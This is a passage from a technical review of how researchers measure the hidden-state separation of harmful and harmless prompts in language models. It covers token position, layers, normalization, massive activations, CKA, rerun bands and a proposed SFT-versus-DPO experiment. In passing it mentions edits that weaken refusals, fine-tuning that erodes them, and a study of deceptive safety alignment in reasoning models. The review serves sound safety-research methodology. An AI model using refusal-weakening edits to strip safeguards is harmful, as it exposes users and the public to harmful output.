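The increases probably occur because the template gives every prompt the same ending. Without it, the last token is whatever the user typed last, such as a full stop or part of a noun. Hidden states depend strongly on the current token, so varied endings increase the spread within each group and lower the separation. With the template, the last token is usually a fixed marker just before the answer. Chat models also learn to refuse from that position, which could widen the gap between the means.

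Tokenizer differences also complicate comparisons on raw prompts. Mistral's vocabulary is about an eighth the size of Gemma 2's, so Mistral splits more words into fragments. If a request ends in a rare word, the last token may be the whole word in Gemma and only its final syllable in Mistral. Harmful and harmless prompts with equal token counts under one tokenizer can also have unequal counts under another.

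Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on a single position, but it mixes in tokens that come before the harmful part of the request. It also widens Qwen's lead over Llama from 0.03 at the last token to 1.74.

Lee and colleagues left Gemma out of this comparison of positions because its layers alternate between local attention, which covers only nearby tokens, and global attention, which covers the whole text. This alternation should make little difference for short requests, since Gemma 2's local window is 4,096 tokens. They also left Qwen3 out of their raw-prompt ranking because its template has a setting that turns explicit reasoning on or off, which affects the hidden states. That setting is a problem for chat-format measurements, but it is a slightly puzzling reason to exclude a model from a ranking that uses no template.

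When a model reasons before answering, the end of the prompt is no longer the start of the answer, so the choice of position can change the measured similarity. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, compared the two positions in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and in versions of Llama 3 8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They took the last hidden state before the reasoning began and the last one before the answer began, then computed cosine similarities between harmful and harmless prompts at every layer. The two kinds of prompt were only weakly distinct at the start of reasoning, but at the start of the answer their similarity dropped much further in the deeper layers.

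Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because reinforcement learning usually rewards safe answers rather than safe reasoning. A simpler possible explanation is that the model has more text to draw on by then, including its own conclusions about the request. Zhou and colleagues also argue that the gap explains why some models reason towards a harmful answer and then refuse. But gpt-oss-20B shows the same weak separation at the start, and its reasoning was safe for 99% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, so weak separation before reasoning is compatible with safe reasoning. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary chat model at the end of the prompt could therefore make the reasoning model look less safe only because it has yet to reason, while the chat model is about to answer.

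### Layers, attention outputs and normalization

Relative depth puts models with different numbers of layers on one scale, but models may perform different computations at the same relative depth. Lee and colleagues plotted separation against relative depth and found that the profiles were positively correlated for some pairs of models and negatively correlated for others.

Even models built on the same architecture can peak at very different depths. Six of the eight models in the chat-format group derive from Mistral 7B and have 32 layers, but they peak at layers 1, 12, 13, 19, 22 and 31. The two 48-layer models, Yi 1.5 9B and SOLAR 10.7B, both peak at layer 46. A search restricted to 40–80% depth, like Messenger's, would miss the peak in five of the eight models. In Messenger's data, the chosen layer was 13 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 33 of 42 for Gemma 2 9B. These layers are close to opposite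 ends of the search range, so a wider search might have found higher values outside it.

Lee and colleagues warn that a very early peak may reflect the format of the input rather than the representation behind a refusal. This could apply to Nous-Hermes, whose chat-format peak is at the first layer.

Summing scores over layers, as in the fragility score, avoids having to choose a single layer but gives deeper models higher totals. Averaging removes that advantage and changes the ranking. In the chat-format group, Lee and colleagues compared the ranking from their depth-weighted sum with the ranking from an equal-weight average and found a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was 0.88 when they averaged only the later half of the layers.

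The numbers also depend on where in a layer the vectors are collected. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, collected 10 million vectors each from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the model's width, compared with about 90% for the other two. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

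Wang and colleagues trace much of the low rank of attention outputs to the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's attention heads, which nearly cancels some directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 39% of the dimensions of one layer's attention output recovered 99% of the performance lost by deleting that output, while the same recovery in the residual stream required 97% of the dimensions. If a researcher took one model's vectors from the attention output and another's from the residual stream, the first model would appear to use a third fewer dimensions even if the models were identical.

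The position of the normalization steps can also change the geometry. Most recent models normalize a vector before a layer processes it, dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain. If F is the computation in the attention or MLP part and Norm is this step, the update is

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

Gemma 2 normalizes a second time, just before adding the result to the residual stream:

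$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\mathrm{Norm}\big(F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\big)$$

Suppose that F produces vectors of length 1, 2 and 3 in the same direction for three harmful prompts. With the first formula, the prompts move by different amounts, which adds to the spread within the harmful group. In Gemma 2, all three move by the same amount, which could raise the separation without any change in what the model has learned about harm. The second normalization could also lower the separation, because it would erase the difference between harmful and harmless updates that differed only in length.

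This design may also explain why altered models differ across families. Messenger compared the harmful-versus-harmless direction before and after edits that weakened refusals, and found an average cosine similarity across layers of 0.45 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Gemma 2 9B. The developer of the altered Gemma used a different edit, reporting that the usual one did not work as it had elsewhere because of the extra normalization. The two figures therefore reflect different edits as well as different architectures, and aren't evidence that Gemma's safety training is harder to disturb.

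### Massive activations

The largest distortions of effective rank come from a few huge coordinates. These coordinates arise because each attention head's weights over the tokens it can see must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is relevant. In that case, the weight usually goes to the first token, which every later token can see, but it can also go to punctuation and other delimiters.

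McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied how this "sink" token comes to have a few coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. The large values barely disrupt later computation, because the next layer normalizes its input and responds mainly to the vector's direction. During training, gradients from every later token accumulate at the sink, because all of those tokens attend to it. The large values reduce this gradient, because normalization shrinks it in proportion to the vector's size.

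A single token per text can dominate the variance. Suppose texts are 128 tokens long, one coordinate equals M at the first token and 0 elsewhere, and every other coordinate has a variance of 1. The variance of the large coordinate is then about M²/128. It makes up 99.7% of the total variance if M is 8,000 in a model with 1,536 coordinates, but 0.2% if M is 35 in a model with 4,096 coordinates.

These values of M are realistic. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found coordinates of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. They also counted the principal components needed to explain 50% to 95% of the variance at each layer. In Qwen 2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia, the count collapsed in the middle layers and recovered near the end. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo 2, it declined gradually.

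This seems to conflict with the result of Chakraborty and colleagues, who found nearly all the variance along one direction in the middle layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The choice of tokens may explain the difference. Li and Subramani measured only particular words in each sentence. Llama's tokenizer normally inserts a beginning-of-text marker before the first word, and this marker can act as the sink without entering their data. Qwen 2.5's tokenizer adds no such marker, so an ordinary first word may act as the sink instead. Chakraborty and colleagues pooled all the tokens, which would include Llama's marker. This explanation is untested. OLMo 2 may differ for another reason, since its layers normalize their outputs, which could limit how large a coordinate becomes.

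Chakraborty and colleagues also checked whether large coordinates affected their ranking of eight models. The largest coordinate held 9% of the variance on average and the top five held 19%, which is only a moderate concentration. Capping those five at three standard deviations did not change the ranking. However, they ran this check on the last layer, and the near-total concentration was in the middle layers. The choice of layer explains the difference better than their random sampling of 2,048 token vectors, because a random sample would keep about the same proportion of sink tokens.

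Software can contribute to the contrast between layers. In the library that Wang used for Qwen3-0.6B, the "last hidden state" is the output of the model's final normalization, which already divides each token's vector by its size. Wang's additional per-token normalization therefore had almost no effect on that state.

Scaling every vector to the same length raised the middle layer's covariance effective rank from about 1 to 309 and cut the largest direction's share of the variance from nearly all of it to 5.8%. After this normalization, the sink tokens, one in each of Wang's 256 texts, together make up only about 0.8% of the total squared length. Normalization also reverses the comparison between layers. Without it, Qwen3-0.6B seems to compress its representations to a single dimension and then expand them to 193, but with it, the middle layer has more dimensions than the last. The dip in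 the middle layers may therefore be mostly an effect of a few very long vectors, at least in this model.

Results for two closely related Llama models differ even more. In their study of attention outputs, Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of around 90% of the width, or roughly 3,700 dimensions, for the residual stream in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. Chakraborty and colleagues report about one dimension in the middle layers of Llama 3 8B. One reason is that Wang and colleagues use singular values, which give less weight to the largest direction than eigenvalues do. Another is that they discard any vector whose length is more than five standard deviations from the mean. If one token per text has a far longer vector than the rest, this rule removes it whenever the texts have more than 26 tokens.

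A model can also retain information when its variance collapses. Li and Subramani trained linear probes to identify grammatical features such as tense and number. For English, the probes' accuracy stayed at roughly 90% to 100% in every layer, including those where a few components explained almost all the variance.

Training settings unrelated to safety can also cause differences in massive activations. McClendon and colleagues compared three 410-million-parameter Pythia models with different random seeds, and the three largest sink coordinates differed in each. That alone wouldn't affect effective rank, which doesn't depend on which coordinates are large, but the number of large coordinates and the layer where they appear also varied with the seed. In a smaller model, the peak size was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling weight decay would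 halve the peak and cut its contribution to the variance by three quarters.

Studies of refusal that use only the last token avoid most of this problem, since the sink is usually the first token. The exception is when a prompt ends in a delimiter. If only the harmful prompts ended with a full stop, and that full stop became a sink, the harmful and harmless prompts could be extremely far apart for a reason unrelated to harm. A chat template removes this risk by giving both groups the same last token.

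### Width and the choice of scale

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates and Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024. Whether to compare their ranks as counts or as shares of the width depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. The table gives the participation ratio at both widths when the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α).

| Exponent α | Count, 1,024 | Count, 4,096 | Share, 1,024 | Share, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
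| 0.5 | 521 | 1,800 | 51% | 44% |
| 1 | 34 | 48 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

When the spectrum is shallow, the wider model's dimension count is more than three times as high, but the count as a share of width is nearly the same in both models. When the spectrum is steep, the share drops by almost three quarters because the count barely changes with width. At α = 1, the wider model looks higher-dimensional by count and lower-dimensional by share, although both spectra follow the same rule.

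Chakraborty and colleagues report participation ratio and effective rank as shares of model width. Across their eight models, both shares tended to fall as model size increased, with correlations of −0.51 and −0.41, respectively. Differences in width alone could produce this trend.

Their divisor is the smaller of the model's width and the number of token vectors, so it also changes with the length of the text. Taking 20 tokens from each of 100 texts gives 2,000 vectors, so they divide by 2,000 for a model of width 4,096 and by 1,024 for a model of width 1,024. With 50 tokens per text, they divide by the full width of each model. They then keep each model's highest score over all lengths, so the smaller divisor at short lengths could favour wide models. However, having fewer vectors also lowers the estimated rank, which offsets some of this advantage.

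The exponent α does not depend on width and is much less sensitive to massive activations than the participation ratio is. If the largest of the 1,024 eigenvalues became a thousand times larger, the participation ratio would fall from 34 to 1.01, but α estimated by fitting a straight line to all the eigenvalues on a log–log plot would rise only from 1 to 1.04.

That stability is also a drawback, because α would hardly change if a single direction held over 99% of the variance. Half of the points in the fit come from the smaller half of the eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate from a limited number of prompts. Leaving them out makes α depend on the cut-off, so two values of α are comparable only if the researchers fitted the same range.

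### Comparing relationships between prompts

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem of unequal widths by comparing how two models arrange the same prompts. For each model, it first builds a table with one row and one column per prompt, so the table's size doesn't depend on the model's width. Each entry is the dot product of two prompts' centred hidden states, which is large and positive when the two deviate from the mean in similar directions.

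Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. If X and Y are the centred matrices of hidden states, with prompts as rows, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\lVert XX^{\top}\rVert\,\lVert YY^{\top}\rVert}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and each factor in the denominator is the square root of the sum of one table's squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if the two models' hidden states are uncorrelated across the prompts. Rotating either cloud or multiplying it by a constant doesn't change the result.

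Lee and colleagues computed CKA between each pair of their four main models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families, reading each model at the layer where its separation peaked. To estimate chance similarity, they shuffled the prompts so that the rows no longer matched. In all six pairs, CKA was higher with the prompts matched than in any shuffled run (p < 0.001). The four families therefore arrange these prompts in related ways, even though their separation peaks at different depths.

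The shuffling test sets a low bar. On average, shuffling gives a CKA of exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{N-1}$$

where PR_X and PR_Y are the participation ratios of the two samples. If both are 50, the average is 0.05 with 1,000 prompts, so even a weak relationship would stand out. With only 32 prompts and participation ratios of 20, unrelated models would average 0.65, which someone could easily mistake for strong agreement.

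Two models could also have a high CKA only because both separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the two kinds of prompts formed equal clusters in each model, 4 standard deviations apart in 10 dimensions, and the models agreed only on which cluster each prompt belongs to, their CKA would be 0.47 with many prompts. If the clusters were 20 standard deviations apart in 100 dimensions, it would be 0.97. Differences in style between the prompt collections would have the same effect. Choosing the layers with the most separation makes a high CKA of this kind more likely. A stricter test would shuffle prompts only within the harmful and harmless groups, to check whether the models also agree on relationships within each group.

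CKA can also miss a difference that matters for safety, because high-variance directions dominate it. The four prompts in the earlier two-dimensional example have centred hidden states (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the first and third are harmful. Suppose a second model represents the same prompts with a single coordinate, whose values are 1, −1, 0 and 0. It gives the harmful third prompt and the harmless fourth prompt the same representation. Its CKA with the first model is still 0.994, because it reproduces the direction that holds 90% of the first model's variance. If both models had a massive activation, CKA would mostly measure whether the same prompts triggered it in both.

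Tokenization and vector lengths can also affect the result, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. CKA is useful for checking whether models of different widths organize the same prompts similarly, but a high value does not show that they separate harmful requests equally well or that the same directions control their refusals.

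## When a difference can be credited to the training recipe

Even when researchers measure two released models in exactly the same way, the numbers alone can't tell them why the models differ. The usual argument for crediting safety training goes like this:

1. Model A separates harmful from harmless requests more widely than model B.
2. A and B had different safety training.
3. Therefore, the difference in safety training caused the difference in separation.

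The conclusion also requires that no other difference between A and B affects separation, and that a second run of either recipe would give nearly the same result as the first. For models from different developers, the first premise is almost certainly false, and few researchers have tested the second.

Several things besides safety training can make the geometry of two model families differ. Orgad and colleagues saw refusals even in pretrained Qwen models, so part of a gap between Qwen and Llama may predate either model's safety training. Architecture can also contribute, as with Gemma 2's extra normalization, and even weight decay changed the effective rank of small OLMo-style models. Post-training also teaches mathematics, coding and conversation, and in Tulu 3.1 both SFT and DPO raised effective rank on ordinary web text. Even two runs that differ only in random seed end with different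 weights and geometry.

These problems are hard to fix afterwards because each developer usually applies its own recipe to its own base model. A table of released chat models therefore has one recipe per family, and no statistical adjustment can separate the effects of recipe and family. The DPO models at the top of Lee and colleagues' fragility ranking have a similar problem. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that even a public base model and its own chat version differ in training objective, data, duration and implementation all at once.

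### Subtracting the base model

The matched-base control deals with part of this. If T is any geometric measure, M₀ the base checkpoint and M the post-trained model, post-training gets credit only for

$$\Delta T=T(M)-T(M_0)$$

with both terms measured on the same prompts, layer and position.

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong without it. They ran 500 passages of general text through Qwen3-1.7B and recorded the active features at layers 14 and 22 using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. For every pair of features, one from each layer, they averaged the product of the two activations. The 10,000 pairs with the largest averages form a graph that connects features that tend to be active together.

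In this graph, 1% of the active layer-22 features received 42.7% of the total weight in the base model and 42.9% after a short run of reinforcement learning. Shuffling the weights at random in the later checkpoint gave only about 33%, so the concentration was far beyond chance. Someone with only that checkpoint might have wrongly credited this concentration to reinforcement learning.

Subtraction removes the base model's contribution only if post-training leaves that contribution unchanged. ΔT also still includes the effects of the non-safety parts of post-training and any effects that depend on the random seed.

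### The rerun band

To measure the effect of chance, Chen and colleagues repeated each recipe with new seeds. They compared two graphs E and E′ by their displacement:

$$D=1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}$$

Displacement is 0 for identical graphs and 1 for graphs with no connections in common. Replacing 300 of the 10,000 connections gives a displacement of 0.058. The rerun band is the range of displacements between pairs of reruns. A trained model is outside the band if its displacement from the base is larger than the displacement between any two reruns.

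The training task was function calling, in which a model writes commands for other software, so none of the training was for safety. For SFT and DPO, the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which here made up 0.37% of the parameters. For reinforcement learning, they trained all the weights with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the average.

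| Training | Between reruns | From the base | Outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT, 29 steps | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
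| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

The distance between two SFT reruns of Qwen is more than half the distance from either rerun to the base model. Even so, the change after SFT is well outside its band in both models. The change after DPO is at the edge of its band at all three training lengths, and the change after GRPO is inside its band.

GRPO still raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems from 53% to about 89%. The GRPO band is also wider than a band from seed differences alone, because the runs had different lengths and one had a different reward. A band can also hide a change that all the runs share. Suppose every run replaces the same 80 connections plus 100 others of its own. Each run is then 180 replacements from the base, but two runs are 200 apart, so the shared change falls inside the band.

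Hardware mattered as much as the seed. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the base model's graph on a different type of GPU, with the same weights, text and code, it moved by 0.037, about the distance between two SFT reruns. Their original analysis had mixed GPU types. In it, 0, 2 and 4 of the DPO runs fell outside the band at 12, 29 and 60 steps, which they interpreted as an effect that grew with training. When they used a single GPU type, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the interpretation.

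A graph of co-active features is quite different from the measures that safety studies use. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the layer-22 hidden states, using CKA and the distance between states, and every SFT run was outside its band on both measures. For DPO at 29 steps, two of the four runs were outside the band for distance and none were outside the band for CKA, so each measure needs its own band. Wang's three seeds per setting in Qwen3-0.6B give a rough idea of how much effective rank varies on ordinary text. Bands for separation and for effective rank on harmful requests still have to be measured.

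### What four reruns can establish

One of the Qwen SFT runs lies 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. That standard deviation is calculated from six distances between only four runs, which are too few to support a very small p-value.

The null hypothesis is that the base is no different from one more rerun, so that swapping the labels of the k + 1 models would leave all the probabilities the same. Call a model the odd one out if its distance to every other model is larger than every distance among the others. At most one model can be the odd one out. Suppose A and C both were, and take any third model G. Because A is the odd one out, A must be farther from G than C is. Because C is the odd one out, C must be farther from G than A is. Both can't be true. Each of the k + 1 models has the same chance of being the odd one out, and these chances can't add up to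 more than 1, so for the base

$$p\le\frac{1}{k+1}$$

With four reruns, the strongest possible result is therefore p ≤ 1/5, however far away the base is. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns, all outside the band. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, which were 0.0298 to 0.0390 from one another and 0.0571 to 0.0635 from the base, giving p ≤ 1/21. Even this result depends on a slightly artificial null hypothesis, because it treats the base as a possible rerun when every run starts from it.

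Comparing two recipes takes fewer runs. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put one group entirely above the other. If the recipes had the same effect, the probability that the two groups' ranges would not overlap is therefore at most 1/35. The ranges of the four SFT and four DPO runs of Qwen did not overlap at 29 steps. But the SFT runs had ten times the learning rate and different data, so the result applies to the two recipes as a whole and not to their loss functions alone.

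Released models rarely allow a comparison between repeated runs, because developers usually publish only one checkpoint per stage. Chen and colleagues found that SFT moved Tulu 3's representations by 0.331 and DPO moved them by 0.204. Two public RLVR runs from the same DPO checkpoint moved them by 0.042 and 0.094, and the results were 0.097 apart, farther than either was from that checkpoint. With only one pair of repeated runs, the strongest bound a test can give is p ≤ 1/3.

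### Different recipes on the same base

Several groups have trained their own models, changing the recipe while keeping the base model fixed. In the study most relevant to refusal, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) applied three recipes to three base models. The recipes were ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and the preference method ORPO.

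The first figure in each table cell is the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests from WildJailbreak, and the second is the refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| SFT | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
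| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

Within one family, switching from SFT to ORPO lowers the rate of harmful answers by 26.0 percentage points in Llama and 16.5 in Qwen. Comparing the SFT version of Qwen with the ORPO version of Llama would show a difference of 13.5 points, and comparing the SFT version of Llama with the ORPO version of Qwen would show 29.0. Both of these comparisons confound the effect of the recipe with the difference between families.

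Nguyen and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for every model as a difference of means over 256 pairs of prompts. In all three families, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning, so the pattern follows the training recipe. This may be partly because ORPO's loss includes the ordinary SFT loss. The position of the measurement may also contribute, if the hidden states came from before the reasoning.

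Other patterns varied by model family. After ORPO, the gap between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the hidden states, peaked in the middle-to-late layers in Llama and Qwen but kept growing into the late layers in Gemma. Transferring internal values between runs on harmful and harmless prompts tested which components caused refusal. In Qwen, the MLPs mattered most under all three recipes. In Llama, an attention head had the strongest effect after SFT, but the MLPs did after the other two recipes. In Gemma, the effects were spread evenly after SFT and ORPO but concentrated in a few MLPs after SFT with reasoning. Neither the recipe nor the family alone would have been enough to predict these results.

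The researchers trained each combination of model and recipe only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between repeat training runs. ORPO also trained on 11,179 prompts, while the other recipes used 20,000. The behavioural measurements were noisy too. When the researchers ran the same Gemma checkpoint twice, it refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts the first time but complied with them the second time.

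The other controlled studies concern behaviours unrelated to refusal. Wang and colleagues, having argued against public comparisons, trained Llama 3.1 8B to be more or less repetitive and more or less sycophantic. For each checkpoint they found the low-dimensional subspace of neuron activations associated with the behaviour, then compared it with the base model's subspace. If U_a and U_b are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two subspaces of r dimensions, the overlap is

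$$S=\frac{1}{r}\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b\rVert^2$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. S is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT rewrites the geometry while "reward optimization" mostly reuses it, although the runs they describe that way are all DPO.

DPO may have preserved most of the geometry simply because it changed the models less than SFT did. On the paper's two behavioural measures, the models trained towards and away from sycophancy ended 0.03 to 0.04 apart after DPO and 0.32 to 0.44 apart after SFT. A model whose behaviour has barely changed would probably keep most of its geometry.

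Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided released models for the same reason and trained SFT and reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen 2.5 7B on identical data. They fitted one dictionary of features to the base and trained models. The models shared most features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, whereas reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued throughout training. Performance outside mathematics differed too. Qwen 2.5 7B's score on a test of common-sense questions fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

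*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods that learn from a fixed set of worked solutions instead of generating new ones. All six used the same mathematics solutions and started from the chat version of Qwen3-4B. SFT and RIFT, a variant that weights each solution by its reward, produced nearly identical hidden states, with a CKA above 0.99 at every layer. The DPO model differed most, and its CKA with two of the other methods fell from about 0.93 in the early layers to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards. The paper reports the same overall pattern of weight changes in Llama 3.2 3B.

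These values compare the methods with one another, not with the starting model, so they don't show which model moved away from it. On grade-school mathematics, the starting model scored 94.0%, the DPO model 94.2% and the SFT model 87.6%. These scores hint that the DPO model may have stayed close to the starting model while the others moved away.

Nikolich and colleagues also show that a shared seed can make different methods look alike. With the same seed, the weight changes from SFT on all solutions and SFT on only the correct ones had a cosine similarity of 0.996. Two runs of the same method with different seeds had a similarity of 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, mostly because LoRA's random starting values differed. Blending the two seeds' weight changes did not noticeably raise the loss, so the runs had reached equivalent solutions with very different weights.

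Chen, Wang, Shi and their colleagues agree that SFT moves a model's internals farther from the base than DPO or reinforcement learning does, and the accuracies in the study by Nikolich and colleagues are consistent with this. They used different measures on models from two families, which makes the agreement more convincing. In both the Chen and Nikolich studies, however, DPO had a tenth of SFT's learning rate, as is customary, and far fewer examples. DPO as people normally run it seems to move models less, but nobody has yet shown that the DPO loss is the reason. None of these three comparisons with the base involved training a model to refuse.

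### When earlier training changes the effect of later training

The matched-base control assumes that the base model adds something to the result but doesn't change how the recipe works. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a case where the base model does change how the recipe works. They took an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and continued training it in separate branches, each on 500 million tokens from one of six sources. One source was ordinary web text, and another was safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. Every branch then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal.

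After SFT, the web and safety branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Running the same DPO on general helpfulness data then lowered refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, averaged over three test sets and three seeds. GRPO on a simple arithmetic task lowered refusal by 16.9 and 6.1 points, though both branches learned the arithmetic equally well.

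The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two branches on both safety text and a second kind of web text. During DPO, refusal on AdvBench fell by 2.6 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 12.7 points in the branch trained on it first. The effect also appeared in Pythia 1B, though its branches were less well matched after SFT.

The safety branch also refused more harmless prompts, so its protection did not come from judging harm better. The protection also faded when safety text made up a smaller share of pretraining. On the unfiltered test sets, the advantage fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion (with a standard deviation of 4.5 across seeds) and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. A few hundred million tokens of safety text would therefore make little difference to a fully trained model, but a developer that ends pretraining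 with a much larger special mixture might still see an effect.

Lu and colleagues measured only behaviour, so nobody knows whether the hidden states after SFT would have revealed the difference between the branches. Their result means that the same recipe can affect two models differently even if they behave alike beforehand. A difference in ΔT between Llama and Gemma could therefore come from the base models even if both developers had used the same post-training data.

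Comparing successive stages of one model avoids differences between families, but several things still change together from one stage to the next. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B from its base through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, testing at each stage whether the weights that support harmful answers were separate from those needed for other abilities. Up to and including SFT, most of the apparent separation depended on the model's refusals and vanished when they suppressed those refusals, but from DPO onwards some of it remained despite the suppression.

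That makes DPO a plausible cause, and Mistral 7B's chat version shows no such separation, which suggests that instruction training alone is not enough. But the DPO checkpoint has also had more training, on different data, and started from a model that had already been through SFT. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate the effect of alignment from that of additional training. They also measured weights rather than hidden states.

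### A design for two recipes in two families

Suppose we want to test whether DPO on safety data separates harmful from harmless requests more widely than SFT on the same refusals, and whether the wider separation makes refusals last longer. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B would be suitable base models. Both have 32 layers and hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, so differences in depth and width would not confound the comparison between them. OLMo's pretraining data is also public, so it can be searched for safety text.

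Every run would start from the base checkpoint with the same general SFT data, after the researchers had removed any refusals from it. It would then continue in one of three ways:

- SFT on a safety set, with refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for borderline harmless ones
- DPO on the same prompts, with the same responses as the preferred ones and a rejected response added to each
- SFT on unrelated harmless prompts, matched to the safety set in number and length

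The unrelated prompts control for the effect of extra training. The researchers would choose a learning rate for each method in pilot runs, then compare SFT and DPO at the first checkpoint that refuses 90% of the prompts in a development set. Without this matching, the method that trained the model more heavily would probably show the wider separation.

Using four seeds for each option in each family takes 24 runs. The seed controls data order and any random starting values. If SFT and DPO had the same effect, the chance that all four DPO runs would exceed all four SFT runs would be 1/70 in one family and 1/4,900 in both. The runs would provide little evidence about how either recipe differs from its base, because the corresponding chance would still be at least 1/5 in each family.

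The researchers would use 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, matched in topic and style. Half the pairs would be used to fit the direction and half to test it. With 500 independent test prompts per class, a separation of 4 would have a standard error of about 0.11. Because the researchers do the chat training themselves, they can use the same template for both families. The main outcome, fixed in advance, could be held-out separation at the template's last token, averaged over the later half of the layers. The researchers would also run the same checkpoints, including both base models, on 10,000 web passages to see whether effective rank had changed on all text or only on harmful requests. Every run should use the same type of GPU.

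The behavioural outcome is how many refusals each model loses. The researchers would give every finished SFT and DPO model the same short fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. Before and after, they would count harmful answers to requests from a collection they had used nowhere else. They would also count refusals of harmless prompts, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score well.

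In a hypothetical comparison, separation averages 4.0 standard deviations after SFT and 5.0 after DPO in Llama, and 3.0 after SFT and 4.1 after DPO in OLMo. DPO adds about one standard deviation in each family. Someone who compared only the SFT version of Llama (4.0) with the DPO version of OLMo (4.1) would conclude that the recipe made no difference.

Several results would count against the hypothesis. If DPO gave lower separation than SFT in either family, the general claim would be wrong, even if it held in the other family. If the ranges overlapped, the hypothesis would have no support. To argue that the methods are equivalent, the researchers would need to have chosen in advance the smallest difference they cared about, perhaps 0.5. If the control runs widened separation as much as the DPO runs did, the safety data would not be the cause. And if the DPO models had wider separation but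 lost their refusals just as quickly as the SFT models, that would contradict the claim about durability but not the one about geometry.
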